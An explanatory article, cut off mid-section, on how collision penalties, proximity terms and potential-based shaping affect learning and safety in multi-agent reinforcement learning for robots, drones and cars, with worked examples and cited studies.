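# Collision penalties and reward shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning

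## Why collision avoidance uses both a rare penalty and continuous shaping

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by numerical scores called rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learners share one environment, such as drones in the same airspace, cars merging onto the same road, or robots on the same warehouse floor. They have to reach their destinations without hitting one another, and designers usually build both aims into the rewards. A collision penalty is a large negative reward that a learner receives only when it hits something. Researchers call it sparse because most steps have no penalty. A shaping term, also called a dense reward, is a smaller reward or cost that a learner receives at many or all steps, such as a cost for coming close to a neighbour.

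*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) surveys the rewards that researchers use for automated driving and recommends combining a sparse penalty for crashes with a continuous term for risky driving. A small invented example shows why.

### Two robots crossing a room

Two wheeled robots, A and B, start at adjacent walls of a room. Each has to reach the opposite wall, eight metres away, so their straight paths cross in the middle. Ten times a second, each robot reads both robots' positions and speeds and chooses its own speed and heading. Each robot is an agent. Its policy, the rule that turns its readings into actions, is a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the crossing.

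After every action the robot receives a number, the reward. Its aim is the highest return, which is the sum of rewards from now until the episode ends, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 that arrives 50 steps (five seconds) from now counts as 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, explains that discounting keeps the return finite when a task has no end and favours reaching the goal sooner.

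Many systems that learn to avoid collisions use a policy gradient method. The robots run a batch of episodes with some randomness in their choices, and the algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. A return counts as high if it exceeds the prediction of a second network, the critic, which estimates the return from each situation. If the critic predicted 7 as robot A neared the middle of the room and A then collected only 2, the algorithm makes A's choice there less likely.

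The reward at each step typically has this form:

reward = task reward − P × c − w × h

The task reward is for doing the robot's job. Here it is 1 point per metre of progress, minus 0.01 per step to discourage delay. c is 1 at the step when the robots touch and 0 otherwise, so P is the collision penalty. The closeness measure h is 0 while the gap between the robots is more than half a metre and rises steadily to 1 at contact. The proximity penalty is w × h, where the weight w sets how much closeness matters.

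Real rewards follow the same pattern with more terms. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing quadrotors that earn 1 point for each metre of progress toward the next gate. A proximity penalty starts when the nearest opponent is within 20 centimetres, twice the collision radius, and rises very steeply as the gap closes. For a drone at 20 metres per second, their formula gives a penalty per step of about 0.001 at 20 centimetres, 0.04 at 15 and 1.2 just before contact. Hitting an opponent then subtracts a fixed 1 point plus an amount that grows with the speed of impact.

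### A thousand practice crossings

In a hypothetical example, A and B practise the crossing 1,000 times early in training. Five episodes end in a collision, 60 more contain a near miss, and in the remaining 935 the robots stay at least half a metre apart.

| Episodes | Number | Collision penalty | Proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 5 | −P, at one step | a cost on the steps leading up to contact |
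| Near miss | 60 | zero throughout | a cost on every close step |
| Wide crossing | 935 | zero throughout | zero throughout |

With the collision penalty alone, a near miss scores no worse than a wide crossing, a flaw that Abouelazm and colleagues also find in driving rewards. A near miss can score better if it takes fewer steps. For example, if cutting close takes 80 steps and swinging wide takes 90, the undiscounted returns are 8 − 0.80 = 7.20 and 8 − 0.90 = 7.10. As long as the robots don't collide, the policy gradient makes cutting close more likely.

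In the long run, the collision penalty corrects this. Five of the 65 close passes ended in contact, so with P = 10 a close pass incurs an average penalty of about 0.77, far more than the 0.10 it saves. But if the algorithm updates after every 100 episodes, about 61% of batches (0.995¹⁰⁰) will contain no collision, and in those batches all the evidence favours cutting close. The penalty also comes late. The mistake may have been to enter the middle of the room at full speed three seconds earlier, and the penalty doesn't distinguish that step from the thirty that followed. Raising P discourages collisions more strongly but makes the updates noisier.

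The proximity penalty is nonzero in 65 episodes instead of 5, and only about one batch in 800 would contain no close pass. The penalty also applies during the approach, while an agent still has time to turn.

More practice would eventually fix the shortage of collisions, but the collision penalty has another weakness that practice would not fix. Once the robots are precise enough to pass at 20 centimetres without touching, such passes incur no penalty and still earn the 0.10 advantage of cutting close, so the best policy leaves almost no margin. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured this with a single learner, a simulated robot arm reaching past two pillars whose size and exact position it could not observe. The arm learned to clear the pillars by 9.6 millimetres without a proximity term and by 47.9 millimetres with one. When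 Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 30 millimetres to 55, the arm trained without the term reached its goal safely in fewer than 10% of attempts, compared with more than 88% for the arm trained with it. Raising the collision penalty by a factor of 25 to 50 instead of adding the term produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The margin gained from the proximity term made paths about 19% longer.

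Closeness is only a proxy for danger. Two robots rolling side by side at the same speed, 30 centimetres apart, are in little danger, while two robots heading straight for each other from two metres away may have only a second to react. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore prefer time-to-collision, the time until contact if both vehicles keep their current speed, to plain distance. Setting w too high may also produce a robot that hardly moves. And without a separate collision penalty, a crash is penalized only slightly more than a near miss, which understates how much worse it is. For example, with w = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 per step for driving into B and 0.08 for passing it at 10 centimetres.

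### What happens after contact

A terminal collision ends the agent's episode, so the agent loses all later rewards as well as receiving the penalty. After a non-terminal collision, it receives the penalty and continues. If A hits B halfway across the room and P = 10, a terminal collision reduces A's total reward by 13.6 points, 10 from the penalty and 3.6 that A would have earned over the remaining four metres.

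Ending the episode on collision can also encourage crashing. A robot stuck behind an obstacle loses 2 points if it waits 200 steps at a penalty of 0.01 per step. If the collision penalty P is 1, it loses only 1 point by crashing. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem for a car whose path is blocked.

Papers differ on whether a collision ends the episode. In Hao's work, the episode continues after the arm touches a pillar. Geles and colleagues end the episode after most mid-air contacts but let a random 10% continue, because real drones sometimes stay airworthy after a light touch and the policy should learn to recover. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which drones must catch an evader in a net, uses both approaches in one reward. When a pursuer's body hits the evader, both receive a soft penalty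 and the chase continues, so that the pursuers can learn avoidance gradually while still aiming for the catch. When two pursuers hit each other, the episode ends, because pursuers had learned to spread out more slowly under soft penalties.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Any added reward may teach the agent something other than the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the standard example, a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

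In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step the discounted change in that score:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the situation after the step. To see why this is harmless, add up the shaping over three steps, discounting each as the return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

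The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). However long the episode, only its first and last situations affect the total. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). The robot does not choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds however the environment behaves. The robot also cannot increase the total by moving in a loop, because even if some steps earn a positive reward, the total is the same for every route.

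When a collision ends the episode, Φ must be set to zero in that final state. If the designer forgets this and Φ is strongly negative at contact, the leftover term acts as an unintended extra collision penalty.

An ordinary proximity penalty punishes an agent for being in a situation, whereas potential-based shaping rewards it for improving its situation. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws this contrast between the two ways of using the same score. Suppose h runs through 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 during a close pass. With w = 0.1, the proximity penalty adds up to 0.18, which lowers the return of the close crossing to 7.02. The wide crossing still returns 7.10, so it is now the best policy.

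The same closeness can instead serve as a potential, Φ = −w × h. Without discounting, A's shaping reward is −0.03 on each of the two steps of its approach and +0.03 on each of the two steps of its departure, for a total of zero. The discounted total is also zero because the potential is zero before and after the pass. The close crossing is therefore still worth 7.20 and remains the best choice. The negative reward during the approach comes before any contact, so it may help a learner learn sooner to avoid contact, but the shaping gives it no lasting reason to leave more room.

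A designer who wants agents to keep a margin between them should not want a guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Hao acknowledges this, calling the proximity term a reward augmentation that changes the best policy by construction.

### When both robots are learning

Up to this point B could have been a moving obstacle. If B is learning too, A faces a different problem, because B's policy is part of A's surroundings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula, which for two robots becomes

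T_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T(s′ | s, a, b) × π_B(b | s)

The left side is the probability, as A experiences it, that action a in situation s leads to s′. The right side averages over every action b that B might take, weighting each by its probability under B's current policy π_B. The probabilities that A is trying to learn therefore change whenever B's policy changes.

Suppose B at first gives way nine times in ten, and the robots collide whenever neither yields. Going first then gives A an average penalty of 10 × 0.1 = 1 point. As B keeps learning, it soon gives way only half the time, and A's average penalty for the same move rises to 5 points, though A's policy has not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed, and that the usual convergence proofs for single-agent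 methods no longer apply. The result about potentials also changes, because with several agents it concerns equilibria rather than a single best policy.

Geles and colleagues found that a drone policy's good safety record can depend heavily on which policies it races against. Four drones that trained together, each with its own network, avoided one another almost perfectly by settling into complementary racing lines. When the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average.

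A collision between learners can also have more than one cause. Tracing an outcome to its causes is called credit assignment. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) divides it into a temporal part, which action mattered, and a structural part, which agent or component was responsible. If B swerves into A while A is driving straight, both receive −10, and the algorithm makes A less likely to drive straight. A proximity penalty does not solve this, because B's approach raises h for both robots. A penalty shared by the whole team also penalizes agents that had no part in the crash. The reward in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a team-wide collision penalty of this kind, in addition to each drone's own proximity and collision penalties.

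Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, tried to assign blame more precisely among simulated cars joining a motorway. They note that the car exposed to a collision risk may not be the one causing it. Their reward combines a collision penalty with a term for the time gap to the car ahead. They also estimate how much each car's action raises the risk of the worst outcomes compared with a safe reference policy, and they require larger corrections from the cars that raise it most. In dense traffic, their system crashed 56% less often than the best method they compared it with. The system also places explicit limits on each car's risk, so this figure does not show how much assigning blame contributed.

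## How a large penalty adds noise to learning: the overtaking example

Raising the collision penalty makes a learner's updates noisier. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) calculated the size of this effect in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* and concluded that a penalty alone cannot make a learned driver safe enough for the road. Their example is a single car learning to overtake.

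### How large the penalty has to be

An attempt without an accident returns between −1 and 1. Smooth, completed overtakes score high, and staying stuck in the lane scores low. An accident returns −r, where r is the collision penalty. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average return by p × r.

Suppose a completed overtake returns 1, an abandoned one returns 0, and a crash returns −r. A cautious policy that completes 600 of 1,000 attempts and never crashes averages 0.6. A bold policy that completes 950 and crashes once averages (950 − r)/1,000, so it does better than the cautious policy when r = 100 (0.85) but worse when r = 1,000 (−0.05).

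If the bold policy instead crashes only once in 10,000 attempts, a penalty of 1,000 lowers its average return by 0.1, and it again has the higher average return until r exceeds 3,500. Ordinary returns can differ by at most 2, so the penalty hardly affects the choice of policy once p × r is far below 1. To hold accidents to probability p, the designer therefore needs r well above 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest p = 10⁻⁹, which requires r well above a billion.

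### The variance of the return

The variance of the return R is the average of R² minus the square of the average. Accidents contribute p × r² to the average of R², and the other attempts cannot contribute less than zero. The average return is at most pr + (1 − p) away from zero. Together these give the paper's Lemma 3:

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

When p is small and r is at least 1/p, the first term dominates and the variance is about pr².

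If p = 0.001 and r = 1,000, the penalty only just reaches 1/p. The bound is then 1,000 − 4 = 996, which means a standard deviation of about 32. Without accidents, the standard deviation would be at most 1.

A batch of 1,000 episodes has no accidents about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), one accident another 37%, and two or more the remaining 26%. Each accident lowers the batch's average return by one point, which is also the difference between completing every overtake and abandoning every one. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 episodes, but would take at most 100 if accidents never happened. With a penalty of r = 10,000, it takes 10 million.

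This noise carries over to the policy gradient. The simplest version of the algorithm multiplies each episode's return by the change that would make that episode's actions more likely. An accident therefore lowers the probability of every action in its episode, including sensible ones, 1,000 times as strongly as a completed overtake raises the probability of its actions. Batches without an accident favour bold driving, as collision-free batches favoured cutting close in the room-crossing example.

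### What an accident does to the critic

A critic usually learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the return, so each correction is proportional to the error. The simplest critic is a single number that moves 1% of the way toward each new return. After a long run of bold driving without an accident, it is near 0.95. One accident then moves it to about −9. The next completed overtake is 10 points better than predicted and the next abandoned one is 9 points better, so the algorithm reinforces both. The critic takes about 230 ordinary episodes to get back to within a point of its earlier value.

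In a neural network, the disturbance can spread to unrelated situations. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed that under plain gradient descent, doubling the size of the targets doubles the updates to the network's last layer and quadruples those to the layers below. One very large target can push the parameters to a region where errors are high. Adam, a common optimiser that divides each update by its typical recent size, seems to cancel many differences in scale, according to *Return-based Scaling* (2021). It should help less with a rare accident, because the typical size is then based mostly on ordinary updates. After the accident, the typical size stays inflated for a while, which shrinks ordinary updates.

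Some newer critics replace the squared-error loss with a classification loss. As *Start Classifying* (2026) describes the method, the designer divides a fixed range of returns into bins, the network predicts a probability for each bin, and the value is the probability-weighted average. A target far from the current estimate therefore no longer produces a proportionally larger correction. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that such critics handle noise and shifting targets better. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer them. Their loss is better aligned with the mean absolute error, which controls the learned policy's shortfall better than the mean squared error does.

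A range of 1,000 points is also a problem when it is divided into 100 bins, because each bin is 10 points wide and completed and abandoned overtakes fall into the same one. Smoothing each target over neighbouring bins recovers part of the difference. *ScenePilot* (2026) avoids the wide range by training a separate critic for risk alone. This critic's output and targets stay between 0 and 1, and a distance-based potential gives it a learning signal between collisions.

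### Clipping and normalisation

Reward clipping limits each reward to a fixed range, often −1 to 1, before learning. This keeps updates to a manageable size, but it also reduces the penalty for an accident from 1,000 points to 1. At p = 0.001, the average penalty is then 0.001, and bold driving is the best policy again. van Hasselt and colleagues give a similar case from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which clipping reduces the reward for eating a ghost from 1,600 to 1. Leaving rewards unclipped can be worse. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), baseline agents trained without clipping learned nothing on at least half of 57 Atari games.

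Gradient clipping shortens any update that exceeds a set length. This protects the network from a single very large step, but the accident still determines the update's direction. Clipping also lowers the effective penalty to a value nobody chose. If it halves the updates from batches with an accident and leaves the others unchanged, a penalty of 1,000 acts roughly like one of 500.

Return normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 32, the difference of 1 between completing and abandoning an overtake shrinks to about 0.03. In a batch without an accident, the bold policy's returns have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the same difference becomes 4.6. So if the algorithm normalises each batch separately, the weight of a completed overtake varies about 145-fold depending on whether the batch includes a single crash.

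Raising the penalty r doesn't help either. A single accident among 1,000 episodes has a standardised value of about −32 however large r is, but doubling r halves the standardised difference between success and failure.

The PopArt method of van Hasselt and colleagues is steadier because it normalises the critic's targets with running statistics. It also adjusts the network's last layer whenever those statistics change, so that the predictions stay the same. If the statistics are updated with a step size of 1/10,000, no normalised target can exceed 100 in magnitude. PopArt repaired learning on the Atari games with unclipped rewards. However, accidents remain just as rare, and the critic still has to learn differences of a few hundredths alongside very large outliers.

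Normalising within small groups can have the opposite effect and make collisions count too little. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner for one car, using a fixed model to predict how the surrounding traffic would react. For each traffic scene, it sampled a group of trajectories and scored them against one another. The standard algorithm, GRPO, divides these relative scores by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation is large in a group with a collision and small in a group of safe trajectories that differ only in comfort, so after the division comfort counts about as much as avoiding a crash. The planner's collision-avoidance score, out of 100, fell from 94.83 before reinforcement learning to 93.87 after it. Dividing by the same constant in every group instead raised the score to 97.32.

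### Why subtracting a baseline is not enough

A baseline is a prediction of the return that the algorithm subtracts before each update, and a critic can provide it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a baseline, but they argue that when accidents are rare, it only shifts the noise into the baseline estimate. The algorithm has to estimate the baseline from the same returns, so it becomes as unstable as they are, like the single-number critic that jumped from 0.95 to −9. Even subtracting the exact average return leaves an accident 1,000 points below everything else. A critic that takes the traffic situation as input can do better by lowering its prediction as a collision becomes likely, but it needs many accidents to learn which situations are dangerous.

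No baseline can supply those accidents. A policy makes 1/p attempts on average before its first accident, and the paper treats this as a lower limit on the data needed by any method that learns by maximising the average return. At p = 10⁻⁹ and 25 seconds per attempt, the episode length in the paper's demonstration, one accident takes about 800 years of driving on average.

### Learned goals and a fixed planner

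To fix this, they take collision avoidance out of the learning. The learned policy chooses only what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and, for every nearby car, whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner that does not learn then searches for the path over the next second that best fits these Desires. If the Desire is to give way, for example, the planner penalizes a path unless the car reaches the crossing point at least half a second after the other car.

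The planner rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to another car's predicted position at nearly the same time. A poor choice of Desires can make the drive slow or awkward, but the car still follows only paths that pass these checks. The reward therefore no longer needs a huge penalty, and the variance it caused disappears. The method also breaks each decision into a series of smaller ones. Some of these can be learned from episodes of two or three seconds instead of 25, which reduces the variance further.

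They demonstrated the system on a double merge, where cars arrive from two sides and many need to cross to the other. The policies first learned to imitate human drivers. Half the cars then kept learning while the other half kept their policies fixed, and the halves swapped roles for ten rounds. They used proprietary software, reported no collision rates and did not compare the system with other methods, so the case for the split depends on their argument.

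The guarantee also depends on predicting the other cars correctly. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that for formal safety methods in general, it is hard to check that the assumptions hold in every rare event. A path that is clear for the next second may still lead to a crash that the car can no longer avoid.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, work on this last problem. They take an existing driving policy and estimate the states from which it would stay safe indefinitely. They then look for states outside that set from which a different action could still bring the car back, and a learned correction changes the policy's actions only in those states. The score that trains the correction needs no large penalty. It is 0 if the car reaches an unsafe state first, and closer to 1 the sooner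 the car recovers. In 1,708 simulated urban scenarios, the correction reduced safety incidents by 48%. Neural networks estimate both sets of states, so in practice the formal guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng generalise the problem beyond penalties and call it the curse of rarity. Most driving data carry almost no information about accidents but still add noise to the gradient. They compare a gradient estimate that uses all samples with one that sets the contribution of every non-critical sample to zero. If non-critical samples contribute nothing on average, both estimates are correct on average, but the one that uses all samples is noisier. If gradients are also about equally large in critical and non-critical samples, its variance is at least 1/p times as large, where p is the proportion of critical samples. For example, if one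 sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

Neither assumption fits the overtaking example. Ordinary attempts carry information about how to overtake. Discarding them would also remove only about a thousandth of the variance, because nearly all of it comes from accidents, whose penalty is 1,000 times larger than any other reward.

Making dangerous situations more frequent reduces the noise. Suppose a simulator produces accidents 100 times as often, and the algorithm weights each one a hundredth as much to compensate. The average penalty stays at 1 point, but p is now 0.1 and the effective penalty per accident is 10, so pr² falls from 1,000 to 10.

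In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues used only critical states to train the eight cars nearest to an automated vehicle to make it crash. The reward was 20 for each crash and 0 otherwise. With 99.3% of time steps discarded, the cars learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm made no progress with all the data. In a related experiment, they used critical states to train a single nearby car to make occasional dangerous moves, and weighted the resulting crashes by how likely they were in normal traffic. This let them measure the vehicle's crash rate with about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The results are good evidence that training only on critical states overcomes the rarity of crashes, but they do not cover the noise from a very large penalty.

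Training the driver itself also requires near misses. In an earlier version of their article, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that crashes alone are not enough, because the gradient depends on comparing them with near misses in which the car escaped. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near misses make estimates less variable in crash prediction. A proximity penalty uses the same information. Other methods change where episodes begin. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) starts more episodes from states where the agent can easily fail, and uses short episodes as a sign of such states.

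*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trained the driver on dangerous traffic scenarios that it generated and selected based on the driver's predicted chance of success at that point in training. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this reduced the crash rate by 26% and needed 59% as many training steps to reach the target performance.

### When collisions are common

Early in training, collisions can be far more common than one in a thousand attempts, which weakens much of the argument.

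Suppose a change in the policy cuts the accident probability p by a tenth. The average return improves by 0.1 × p × r, and the random error from n episodes is about r × √(p(1 − p)/n). Both are proportional to the penalty r, so the number of episodes needed to detect the improvement depends on p, not on the size of the penalty. The last column gives the number of episodes at which the improvement equals one standard error.

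| Accident probability | 1,000-episode batches with no accident | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | practically none | 400 |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 37% | about 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9999% | about 100 billion |

At p = 0.2, a penalty of 10 is already enough to make crashing unattractive. The standard deviation of the return is about 4, so standardising shrinks the difference between success and failure only to about a quarter of its original size. Plan-R1 started in this range, with violations in about a fifth of its groups, which helps explain why changing the scaling was enough.

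A penalty of 1,000 at this stage causes a different problem. It lowers the learner's reward by an average of 200 points per attempt, which is a clear signal to avoid accidents. The easiest way to avoid them is to stop overtaking, so the learner may do that before it has practised enough to overtake safely.

The lemma matters most late in successful training. As accidents become rarer, a penalty of 10 no longer deters the remaining ones, and a designer who raises it also raises the variance. Liu and Feng describe the same problem, in which better safety performance leaves fewer events to learn from. With several learners, p also shifts as the other cars' policies change, and the noise makes these shifts hard to detect. With r = 1,000, a rise in p from 0.001 to 0.005 lowers the average return by 4 points, only about twice the random error in a batch of 1,000 episodes.

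## How large a penalty must be to make the best policy safe

Noise affects how easily an algorithm finds the best policy, but that policy may itself be unsafe. If the penalty is too small, even an agent with unlimited practice will collide whenever colliding increases its expected return.

In the overtaking example, the penalty had to be well above 1/p because a bold overtake had only a small probability p of causing an accident. When an unsafe action always ends in failure, a much smaller penalty is enough.

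### The threshold for one agent

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if no failure has happened yet but every sequence of actions leads to one. For example, a car may be approaching a pedestrian so fast and be so close that it will hit them even if it brakes at once. An action is unsafe if it leads to a failure or to an irrecoverable state.

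The analysis assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that failure follows an unsafe action within H steps. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After a failure, the agent receives −C at every step forever.

At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on, which gives a return of

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

At worst, an agent that stays safe earns r_min at every step, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). If the first number is below the second, every safe action beats every unsafe one. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives the condition

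C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.11 per step. Applying that penalty at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), or 10.6, at the moment of failure. Ten steps at the maximum reward total 9.56 after discounting, and a penalty that arrives ten steps later is discounted to 90.4% of its size. The single penalty must therefore be at least 9.56/0.904 = 10.6. For H = 100, C must exceed 1.73 per step, or 173 as a single penalty.

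In the car example, H is at most the time the car needs to stop. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop from 10 metres per second and six seconds from 30. At ten decisions a second, these times are 20 and 60 steps, and the required single penalty rises from 22 to 83. A penalty that is large enough in town may therefore be too small on a motorway.

The threshold depends on the level of the rewards as well as their range. If rewards were between 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the threshold for H = 10 would be negative, because losing all future rewards would already be enough punishment. Many simulated walking tasks include a constant "alive bonus" that has this effect. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their experiments so that the task reward would not already encourage safety.

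The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary, because it compares the best possible unsafe outcome with the worst possible safe one. In the example of two robots crossing a room, a robot earns 0.09 points per step at full speed and loses 0.01 per step standing still. If a robot can stop within a second and standing still is always safe, the threshold is about 2.1. The example's penalty of 10 is therefore more than enough, provided the other robot is only an obstacle.

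Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots. Three failed if they fell over, and the fourth failed if its head touched the ground. The algorithm learned a model of each robot's movements, trained on ten-step sequences simulated with that model, and set C from the formula using the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. It achieved similar or higher returns than four established safety methods that do not learn a model, with far fewer failures. The same algorithm with C = 0 learned about as quickly but failed more often. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer failures and slower learning.

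### Delay, horizon and shaping

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result, again for one agent in a deterministic environment. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. If the agent always fails within a bounded time after leaving this set, there is a finite penalty above which the best policy never leaves it. That policy also earns the highest return of all safe policies.

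Once a penalty is large enough to make the best policy safe, increasing it further does no harm in theory, because that policy never incurs it. The penalty must be larger, but still finite, if the agent can keep collecting rewards after a failure, as it can after a non-terminal collision.

The threshold rises exponentially with the time to failure divided by the agent's horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The next table applies the formula of Thomas and colleagues to three horizons, assuming rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty applied once.

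| Steps until failure | γ = 0.9 (horizon 10) | γ = 0.99 (horizon 100) | γ = 0.999 (horizon 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 65 | 51 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 | 105 |

A penalty 100 steps away has little effect on an agent with a short horizon, so it must be very large to make the best policy safe. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalizing the earliest state from which failure is inevitable. For a car, this is the moment it can no longer stop in time.

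Shaping also changes the threshold. One example is a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the satellite earned 1 point only for holding its target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 point for being near the right distance at any speed, the threshold was 111, because it also earned points in states where it was already moving too fast to recover. Adding deductions for speed and thrust raised the threshold to 136, because they also apply while the satellite is safe.

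A proximity penalty can raise or lower the threshold. It lowers the threshold by making states that lead inevitably to a collision less attractive. But it also reduces the return of safe close passes, which can raise the threshold if the agent has no wider route.

The claim that larger penalties do no harm applies to exact solutions. Massiani and colleagues warn that with approximate methods, an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration or a numerically ill-conditioned problem, in which small errors have large effects. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. The proof does not hold for neural networks, because correcting the value of an unsafe state also changes the predicted values of safe ones. Massiani and colleagues left open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

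Many algorithms, including the one Thomas and colleagues built on, also reward the agent for keeping its actions random. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the theory to this case. A large enough penalty can make the best policy as close to safe as the designer wants, but no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe.

### Failing on purpose to escape step costs

Step penalties can make deliberate failure the best policy, as with the robot stuck behind an obstacle. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a four-state world. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe state that ends the episode, and the other leads to a middle state and then to the goal. The agent loses 1 point per step, so it loses 2 on the safe route. If it also loses only 1 point for entering the unsafe state, the best policy is to fail at once. The safe route is the best policy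 only if the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.

Massiani and colleagues give a similar example with a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away, but gains 1 point per second while falling off the near edge. If the fall takes one second, their formula gives a threshold of 6.9 for a horizon of half a second, 4.3 for two seconds and 5.4 for ten. Lengthening the horizon at first lowers the threshold because the crash at the end of the fall counts for more. Eventually it raises the threshold because the points lost on the drive also count for more.

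Nangue Tasse and colleagues looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the task rewards. Unlike the results above, theirs allows for chance. They proposed

penalty = (r_max − r_min) × D/K

with a minimum equal to the largest ordinary cost. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. K, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a world without chance and falls to 0 when the choices make no difference.

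In the four-state world without chance, D = 2 and K = 1, so the formula correctly gives 2. Suppose instead that the first move leads to the wrong state a quarter of the time, and each attempt to leave the middle state fails a quarter of the time. K falls to 0.5 and the formula gives 4, but comparing the two actions directly shows that any penalty above 2.33 is enough. The formula is therefore not the exact threshold that the 2023 paper presented it as. In a later poster, also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) used diameter and controllability only to bound the smallest sufficient penalty from above and below. They also reported that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does so efficiently in every case.

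Their practical algorithm avoids the calculation by setting the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values that the critic has predicted for any state. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and point out that it adds no settings to tune.

The 2023 experiments started with a small grid containing a square of lava. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its own a quarter of the time. The researchers compared fixed lava penalties from 0 to 5 with a penalty learned by the algorithm, over 10,000 episodes and averaging 70 runs. Small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When random actions were more frequent, the algorithm learned a larger penalty.

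They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among hazards, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and results averaged over ten runs. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. A standard policy gradient method learned short, risky routes and collided often, and so did two methods that tried to enforce a limit of zero collisions. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions, though the robot took longer and earned less. These results show that a penalty of 1 was too small, but the researchers did not try a larger fixed penalty in this task, so it is unclear whether learning the penalty is better than choosing a larger one by hand. In another version, where a collision did not end the episode, the learned penalty still reduced contact with the hazards, but the robot struggled to do its task.

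### Why a fixed penalty cannot set a chosen level of risk

Designers sometimes accept a small risk for better performance. Massiani and colleagues use a two-action example to show that a fixed penalty cannot reliably produce a chosen level of risk above zero.

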